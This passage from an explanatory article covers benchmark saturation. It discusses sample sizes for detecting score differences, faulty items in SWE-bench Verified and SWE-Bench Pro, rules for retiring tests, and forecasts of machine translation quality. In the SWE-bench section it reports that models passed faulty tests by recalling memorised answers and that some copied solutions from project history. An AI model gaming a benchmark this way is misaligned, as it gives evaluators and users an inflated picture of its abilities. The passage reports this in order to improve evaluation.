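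These figures can't be compared directly with the 29 out of 60, because a record can level off when researchers lose interest. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates, and Ott and colleagues estimated that the database contained about a third of published records. The 241 late jumps still suggest that organisers who retire a benchmark as soon as progress stops will sometimes do so just before a new method makes it informative again.

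### How many items it takes to tell 90% from 91%

The cheapest improvement is to publish the uncertainty of each score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving the standard error and the number of items, and comparing two systems item by item. He also gives a formula for the number of items a comparison needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect and V is the variance of the difference on one item. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

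Suppose two systems have true accuracies of 90% and 91%, and each answers its own random sample of questions. Then V = 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.91 × 0.09 = 0.1719. Dividing by 0.01² and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 13,500 questions per system.

If both systems answer the same items, they usually get many of the same ones right or wrong, which removes some of the noise. V becomes d − δ², where d is the share of items that exactly one system gets right.

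| Items that only one system gets right | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 17.2% (errors unrelated) | 13,500 |
| 10% | 7,800 |
| 5% | 3,900 |
| 3% | 2,300 |

With 1,000 items and a d of 5%, a test can't reliably detect a difference smaller than about two points. Translation research has had the same problem. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated that a typical test set of 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to detect a difference of 1 BLEU point, the size of many published gains.

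These calculations assume that the items are independent, but sentences from one article tend to be easy or hard together. Miller found that allowing for this kind of dependence tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The number of items needed grows with the square of the standard error, so a comparison affected to the same degree would need nine times as many.

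Item-by-item comparison requires developers to publish every answer, or at least whether each one was right. Many don't, and publishing answers to a private test can reveal its contents. Error bars can give false confidence because they cover only random variation in which items were sampled. They would not have predicted the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNetV2.

### Larger, newer and harder tests

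Producing good new benchmark items takes a lot of human work. To build SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 problems (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three people reviewed each problem, so the final set of 500 required about 5,100 reviews.

If a system's answers vary between attempts, averaging several attempts at each question is an easier way to reduce noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, averaging ten answers to each lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further attempts help less and less, because they don't reduce the noise that comes from having only 198 questions.

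Akhtar and colleagues recommend renewing tests, for example by rotating a hidden portion. WMT already renews its test set every year, but scores on the new version are not comparable with scores on the old one. Organisers can reduce this problem by running several older systems on both versions to see how much harder the new items are. Renewal also does not always prevent ties. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, both add new items regularly, and both counted as saturated on the index.

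Another approach is to make a test hard enough to last. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models start at 0.1% to 10% accuracy and calls a benchmark that starts at 80% already dead. But scores near zero separate systems poorly too. On 1,000 items, two systems scoring 1% and 2% have 10 and 20 right answers, and this difference is not significant for independent samples. Items that every system fails are also often faulty, as with ImageNet's mislabelled pictures. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that when a leading model fails a task on all of many attempts, the task is most often broken.

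### Serious errors, one language at a time

An average score can rise while dangerous mistakes remain, so evaluators should also report how often a system makes a serious error. This requires deciding which errors are serious for the intended use, as the hospital studies did.

Serious errors are rare in good systems, so measuring how often they occur takes large samples. If a system makes no harmful errors in 300 sentences, the upper limit of the 95% interval for its error rate is still 1%. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from 0.5% takes about 4,700 sentences per system if the samples are independent. People who can recognise a clinical error are expensive, and they also need to mark a human translation for comparison.

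Separate results for each language and subject reveal weaknesses that an overall score hides, such as the poor Somali translations at the Seattle hospital. They also divide the sample, so a test of 1,000 items in 20 languages has only 50 per language. If two systems differ on five of those items, the difference is not significant even if the same system wins all five (p = 0.06). Making 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold will also produce about one significant difference by chance.

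One solution is to choose a few languages and subjects in advance, give each a sample large enough for a firm conclusion, and treat the other results as preliminary findings to follow up. The choice should reflect who will use the system and how much harm an error could do. Choosing the languages with the most data would leave out many of the people most likely to receive a bad translation.

### Retiring a test: SWE-bench Verified

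Each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified is a bug report for a real open-source program. A system has to fix the bug by changing the program's code, and automated tests check the fix. When the benchmark launched in August 2024, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the problems. By February 2026 the record was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

The slowdown led OpenAI to check whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests rejected correct solutions for not using a particular function name that the problem never mentioned. Others checked for features that the description left out.

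That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no system could solve any of them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. The true maximum may differ, because the engineers looked only at problems that o3 often failed and described some of the faulty ones as extremely difficult rather than impossible.

Some models could get past the faulty tests because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, GPT-5.2 mentioned an option that the tests required but the problem didn't describe, and associated it with a later version of the program. When OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, all three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. A higher score on the benchmark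 could therefore mean more exposure to it rather than better programming, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI, as a replacement. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A replacement therefore needs the same checks as the test it replaces, preferably before anyone recommends it.

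### A rule set in advance

Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark creators to decide at the design stage when they will revise or retire a test. One possible rule is to stop ranking the leading systems once two conditions hold for two rounds in a row: the data rule out a difference of more than one point between the first and fifth systems, and outside evidence indicates that their scores are near the ceiling. The second condition protects against retiring a test on which scores have stalled below the ceiling. The rule should also set dates for checking the items, since the tests in SWE-bench Verified were faulty long before progress slowed.

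A fixed rule can be too rigid, because nobody can foresee every way a test will fail. But without one, developers can stop reporting a benchmark when its results no longer suit them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores for MATH-500 or MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. It cautions that developers may omit a score because of cost or marketing as well as saturation. The missing scores also make it harder to compare these models with Indian models, which report their strongest results on those benchmarks.

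### Uses for an old test

A test that no longer separates the best systems can still separate weaker ones. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rated 158 benchmarks using the reported scores of 117 models. On AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, the average score, weighted toward stronger models, was about 89%, but the middle 80% of models still spanned 34 points. Someone choosing a small model to run on a phone could learn a lot from this test, even if the developers of the largest models could not.

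Old tests can also catch regressions, which are abilities lost when a system is changed. Anthropic recommends keeping a set of tasks on which a system should score nearly 100%, and adding tasks to it once the system has mastered them. A drop in the score then signals that something has broken. For translation, the set could have a section for each language, so that developers can see before release if a change improves German but damages Icelandic.

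Running an old test costs little, but a model may keep passing a public one from memory after losing the underlying skill, so some of the items should stay private. Repeating each task also helps, because it can reveal unreliability that a single run misses but daily users will notice. A system that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only 42% of the time, if the attempts are independent.

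### Trials in use

None of these measures shows whether a system helps the people who use it. Anthropic combines test suites with monitoring of the released product, user research and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. This works well when a product has many users and its failures have minor consequences. In a hospital, a safer first step is to have professionals check every output during the trial, as specialists did in the Thai accuracy study.

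Such trials are slow and expensive. The Thai study ran for 15 months, and developers may replace a language model several times in that long. A result for one version may not apply to the next, and a disappointing result may reflect the clinic's staffing or equipment rather than the model. Trials are therefore most worthwhile when errors could do serious harm, or when the benefit depends on what people do with the output. For a new version of a system that has already passed a trial, the regression set and a smaller check during actual use may be enough.

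### When a saturated test needs no replacement

Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that saturation can also mean that systems have mastered the task. They cite a parallel study by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues (2026), which found that models become much less sensitive to small changes in the test setup on tasks where performance is saturated. This is consistent with mastery, since a system that had only learned the quirks of a test would probably fail when the setup changed.

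In such a case a harder test could do damage, because developers would work on improvements that users don't need, and the new test might measure a different skill under the same name. If a company needs to sort satellite pictures into ten types of land use, and a classifier gets 99% of new pictures from the same satellites right, the company would learn little about its own task from a benchmark with obscure categories. Cost or speed may then be a better basis for choosing between systems.

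This argument needs evidence beyond the saturated score. The systems should do equally well on newly collected items that resemble what users submit, and someone should check that the remaining errors are harmless or due to faulty labels. The argument is easier to make for a narrow task than for translation as a whole, which covers thousands of languages and every subject people write about. For example, a hospital might reasonably conclude that Spanish translations of its standard discharge instructions are good enough and spend its evaluation budget on Somali.

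## Forecasts of machine translation and what a saturated score does to them

To predict when machines will translate as well as people, forecasters need a definition of success, and many then extend the trend of some benchmark score until it meets that definition. Both steps become harder as scores approach a ceiling. Two forecasts are specific enough to examine, one from a 2016 survey of AI researchers and one from a translation company in 2022.

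### A survey forecast for 2024

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The survey included 32 milestones, and 42 people answered the one about translation. That milestone required translation "about as good as" that of a person "who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation". It had to be this good "for most types of text, and for most popular languages", including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. The combined forecast gave an even chance of this within eight years, by 2024.

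The paper's abstract describes this as AI outperforming humans at translating languages, but the standard in the survey question was much lower. The question was also only about when the task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build such a system within a year if it chose to.

Researchers have since answered similar questions several times.

| Survey | Estimates for translation | Even chance by |
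|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 42 | 2024 |
| 2019 | 9 | 2029 |
| 2022 | – | 2027 |
| 2023 | about 250 | 2033 at the latest |

The 2019 figure, from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), is the least reliable. One of its nine respondents expected an even chance of human-level translation within a year, and another within 200 years. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the 2016 wording in 2023. Their respondents expected most tasks, including translation, to be feasible within ten years. In its 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the forecast dates for 15 of the 18 milestones they compared with 2016 had moved later.

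The forecast date for translation therefore moved later as the original date approached. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, gives the even-chance year as 2023 in the first survey and 2027 in the 2022 one, so the forecast moved back four years in the six between surveys. (His figure for the first survey differs from 2024 because the researchers asked about dates in two ways and the published forecast combines the answers.) He suggests that people without a worked-out view name a reasonable-sounding number of years, such as five, whenever someone asks. The 2022 respondents also expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker by 2027, although Alexander and two other judges agreed that a program had reached that level in 2019. Their forecast for translation is thus weak evidence that machines had not already reached the translation milestone.

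### Whether it came true

Levermore (2023) checked all 32 milestones in February 2023 and judged that machines could not yet translate as well as a bilingual amateur, though he calls such judgements somewhat subjective. By his count, ten milestones had been met, while the researchers had expected about nine by then.

Levermore scored the forecasts individually using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. That is better than the 0.31 Levermore got by shuffling their forecasts among the milestones, but someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the share that happened, would also have scored 0.21. The researchers were therefore good at predicting how many milestones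 AI would reach, but less good at predicting which ones.

By 2024 machines had probably reached the translation milestone as the survey worded it. In that year's WMT contest, at least one machine outranked the professional reference in 4 of 11 language pairs, and an untrained bilingual should be easier to match than a professional. The survey question allowed a lab one more year to build the system, so the 2025 results also count, and machines did even better in them. The evidence is indirect because neither contest included translations by untrained bilinguals.

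The verdict depends on how one reads three parts of the question:

- "Popular languages" leaves out Icelandic, where people still led clearly in 2025, and Maasai. If the question had asked about most of the world's languages, the answer would be no.
- "Most types of text" could mean most of what people translate, or most kinds of text, including poetry, puns and badly transcribed speech. The second reading is much harder to satisfy.
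- "About as good" could refer to an average rating or to the risk of a serious error. Machines do well on average ratings. Comparing serious errors would require knowing how many an amateur makes, and amateurs probably make plenty.

If Microsoft's crowd workers set the standard, a machine had matched professionals in 2018 and the forecast was six years too cautious. The forecast hasn't come true yet if the standard is a reliable translation of any text. The wording supports a verdict between these, that the forecast was about right. But the researchers' range was wide. Those who answered by naming years gave medians of 3 years for a 10% chance and 15 years for a 90% chance, so any date from 2019 to 2031 would have fallen within it.

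### Time to edit

Translated, a company based in Rome, forecast progress from a measure of its own. Its translators usually start from a machine translation and correct it. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* defines time to edit as

time to edit = seconds spent checking and correcting a segment / words in the segment

Translated collected over 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers, who at first edited Google's translations and later mostly those of the company's own system, ModernMT. According to The Next Web (2023), the average editing time was about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and 2 seconds in January 2023. Translated described the decline as surprisingly linear and expected the average to reach 1 second in about five years.

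Top professionals need about one second to check a colleague's translation that requires no changes. Translated called this point the "singularity", a word that more often refers to explosive progress in AI generally.

The measure has advantages over BLEU. It comes from paid work on many subjects, requires no reference translation, and reflects how much trouble an error causes, so a one-letter mistake that takes a minute to understand counts as a minute.

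But the trend depends on which data Translated chose. The company kept only English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese as target languages, all of which have plenty of data. It also removed every sentence that the translators left unchanged. That group should grow as machines improve, so the average would miss some of the progress. Suppose that edited sentences always take 2 seconds per word and unchanged ones take 1. If the share of unchanged sentences rises from 20% to 50%, the average for all sentences falls from 1.8 to 1.5 seconds per word, while the published figure stays at 2. Translated also removed sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word, which may have hidden some of the worst translations, especially in the early years.

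The extrapolation is a bigger problem. A straight line that falls from 3.5 seconds to 2 in seven and a half years reaches 1 second in early 2028 and zero in 2033. Translators can't check text in zero time, so the decline has to slow down at some point, and the forecast depends on when. The table shows three curves fitted to the two published figures, assuming the first dates from mid-2015.

| Assumption | Time to edit at the end of 2026 | Reaches 1 second |
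|---|---|---|
| Falls by the same number of seconds each year | 1.2 | early 2028 |
| Falls by the same percentage each year | 1.5 | 2032 |
| The excess over 1 second falls by the same percentage each year | 1.6 | never (1.1 seconds in 2041) |

Translated had far more than two data points, and on its chart the straight line fits the past better. The company's explanation is that each step towards human quality takes exponentially more resources, and that computing power, data and better algorithms have supplied them. If so, progress will stay on the line only while those resources keep growing exponentially.

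Logrus Global's *The path to signularity is not linear* argues that the curve must flatten and may never reach the target. It notes that models grew from 7.6 million to 4.7 billion parameters while hLEPOR, an automatic quality score, rose only from 0.49 to 0.6. This is weak evidence about editing time, because an automatic score can flatten for reasons specific to the metric, as BLEU did.

Translated has a commercial interest in the forecast because it sells both machine translation and the work of the professionals who correct it. It counted about 50 errors per 1,000 words in machine translations and about 10 in translations that a top professional had reviewed. By this measure, machine translation in 2022 appears further from human quality than the word "singularity" implies.

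The forecast date is still more than a year away. The high ratings of recent systems don't show whether the forecast is right, because they don't measure how long a translator needs to check a text. Even a perfect translation takes time to read, and a fluent one with a rare, hard-to-spot error may take longer to check than a clumsy one. A fair test would need new figures for the same six languages, calculated with the same exclusions.

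### Steady progress that looks like slowing

Accuracy has a similar problem at the other end of the scale. Suppose a system gets 20% of test items wrong and halves its error rate every year. Its score rises by 10 points in the first year, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third, although the system improves at a constant rate. A forecaster who extended the first year's gain would expect a perfect score a year later, while one who looked only at the latest gains might conclude that the method was reaching its limit.

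The table also shows the same system's scores on a test with 3% wrong labels, assuming the system's answers never match a wrong label. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

| Year | True error rate | Score | Log-odds | Score with 3% wrong labels | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80.0% | 1.39 | 77.6% | 1.24 |
| 1 | 10% | 90.0% | 2.20 | 87.3% | 1.93 |
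| 2 | 5% | 95.0% | 2.94 | 92.2% | 2.46 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 3.66 | 94.6% | 2.86 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 98.8% | 4.37 | 95.8% | 3.12 |
| 10 | 0.02% | 99.98% | 8.54 | 97.0% | 3.47 |

If the labels are correct, the log-odds rise by 0.7 to 0.8 every year, so a forecaster who plots them can see steady progress. Converting the score to log-odds no longer helps when some labels are wrong, because the score flattens near 97% however much the system improves. Between years 4 and 10, a 64-fold reduction in errors adds just over one point. To correct for this, the forecaster would have to know the share of wrong labels, which audits of ImageNet have shown is hard to establish.

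The apparent rate of progress also depends on the unit of measurement. If each item is a segment of text and errors are independent, the share of ten-segment documents with no errors rises from 11% to 35%, 60%, 78% and 88% over the first four years. By that measure, progress is as fast in the second year as in the first. A late gain that looks trivial on the benchmark can also be valuable in practice, because halving a 2.5% error rate halves the number of mistakes people have to find and correct.

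### Linking easy and hard benchmarks

When a benchmark saturates, researchers usually move to a harder one, which interrupts the record. A score of 98% on the old test and 20% on the new one can't go on the same graph. The research group Epoch AI addresses this with its Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on one scale:

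score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α controls how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions. The table applies the formula to two invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 3.

| Capability | Easy benchmark (D = 1) | Hard benchmark (D = 2.5) |
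|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.0% | 1.1% |
| 1.5 | 81.8% | 4.7% |
| 2.0 | 95.3% | 18.2% |
| 2.5 | 98.9% | 50.0% |
| 3.0 | 99.8% | 81.8% |

The easy benchmark separates the weaker models from one another, and the hard one does the same for the stronger models. The researchers use the scores of models tested on both, especially those in the middle, to work out how far apart the two benchmarks are in difficulty. They can then compare a model tested only on the easy benchmark with one tested only on the hard one.

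Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, making the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Because only differences between C and D matter, they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year. The published index uses more convenient numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

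The result doesn't depend heavily on which benchmarks the index includes. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the index with another built from different tests and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. But both indices could miss the same abilities.

The method makes several assumptions that matter for forecasting:

- One number describes a model's ability. This works fairly well on average, but Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images.
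- In the basic formula, a strong enough model can reach 100%. On a test with wrong labels, a nearly perfect model would therefore look weaker than it is.
- Benchmark averages contain enough information. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, it would count almost twice, although the questions would be the same.
- New benchmarks have reliable difficulty estimates. Ho and colleagues think the hardest ones are probably easier than the estimates suggest, because few models have done well on them yet.

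The index removes the artificial slowdown near a ceiling, but a trend can still change. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. In the historical data, the rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, their method for detecting such changes also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

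The index is of limited use for translation, which is not among the five groups of benchmarks that *Frontier Lag* lists: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. A rising index suggests that models are improving in general, but a forecast for Icelandic or Somali would need scores in those languages. The same formula could link the WMT test sets of different years if enough systems translated more than one of them and people rated the translations in the same way.

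### Saturated scores and translators' work

Translators' employment is one test of whether a saturated benchmark means that machines have mastered translation in general, because mastery should leave little work for humans. *Lost in Translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compares parts of the United States where Google Translate use grew at different rates. For each extra percentage point of use, growth in translators' employment was about 0.7 points lower. Frey and Llanos-Paredes estimate that without advances in machine translation, the country would have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023. Most of that period came before large language models, so the effect may have grown since.

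The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in 2025 that employment of translators and interpreters would grow by about 2% over ten years, more slowly than employment overall. Their median pay rose slightly faster than inflation, from $57,090 in May 2023 to $59,440 in May 2024. These pay figures exclude the self-employed. Many translators are freelancers, who may be the first to lose work or accept lower rates, so stable pay among employees is weak evidence of how freelancers are doing.

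Translated gave a more optimistic account in 2022, saying that it had raised its freelancers' pay by an average of 25% by paying them for machine-translated words as well as their own. That figure covers only the company's own freelancers and doesn't show what happened to rates elsewhere. Translated also expected demand for professional translation to grow at least tenfold.

The evidence thus points to weaker demand for translators, but not to the collapse we would expect if machines had mastered translation in general. Employment is an imperfect measure of how good machine translation is. Customers may replace a translator with a worse machine because it is free, and the law may require a hospital to have a translator review even a good machine translation. Cheaper translation can also lead people to translate more texts, some of which need a professional's corrections.

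### A gap today and a lasting limit

The opposite error is to treat a present failure in practical work as a lasting limit. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Many systems were then scoring near the ceiling on standard benchmarks, so readers could easily have concluded that such scores had little to do with paid work and that the gap would last for years.

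Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. In log-odds, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is as large as a rise from 58.7% to 97.5%. The new model still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects, but the original score was a very poor guide to what agents could do a year later.

Specialists make this mistake too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one recent set of problems soon after the survey closed. Later sets may be harder, but the experts appear to have predicted this score years too late. Shorter-term forecasts can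 be more accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, though too low on companies' revenue growth.

Low scores on a hard test therefore call for the same caution as high scores on an easy one. A system that scores 2.5% may be close to a steep rise, but the score alone can't show how close. Results on easier versions of the task, or the share of each project that the system completes correctly, would show progress earlier.

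The cause of the gap also matters. If a system fails because it lacks an ability, as with Somali or the freelance projects, better models may close the gap quickly. But in the Thai eye clinics, a referral rule caused some of the problems, and nobody could have predicted from the trend in the classifier's accuracy when the researchers would change that rule.
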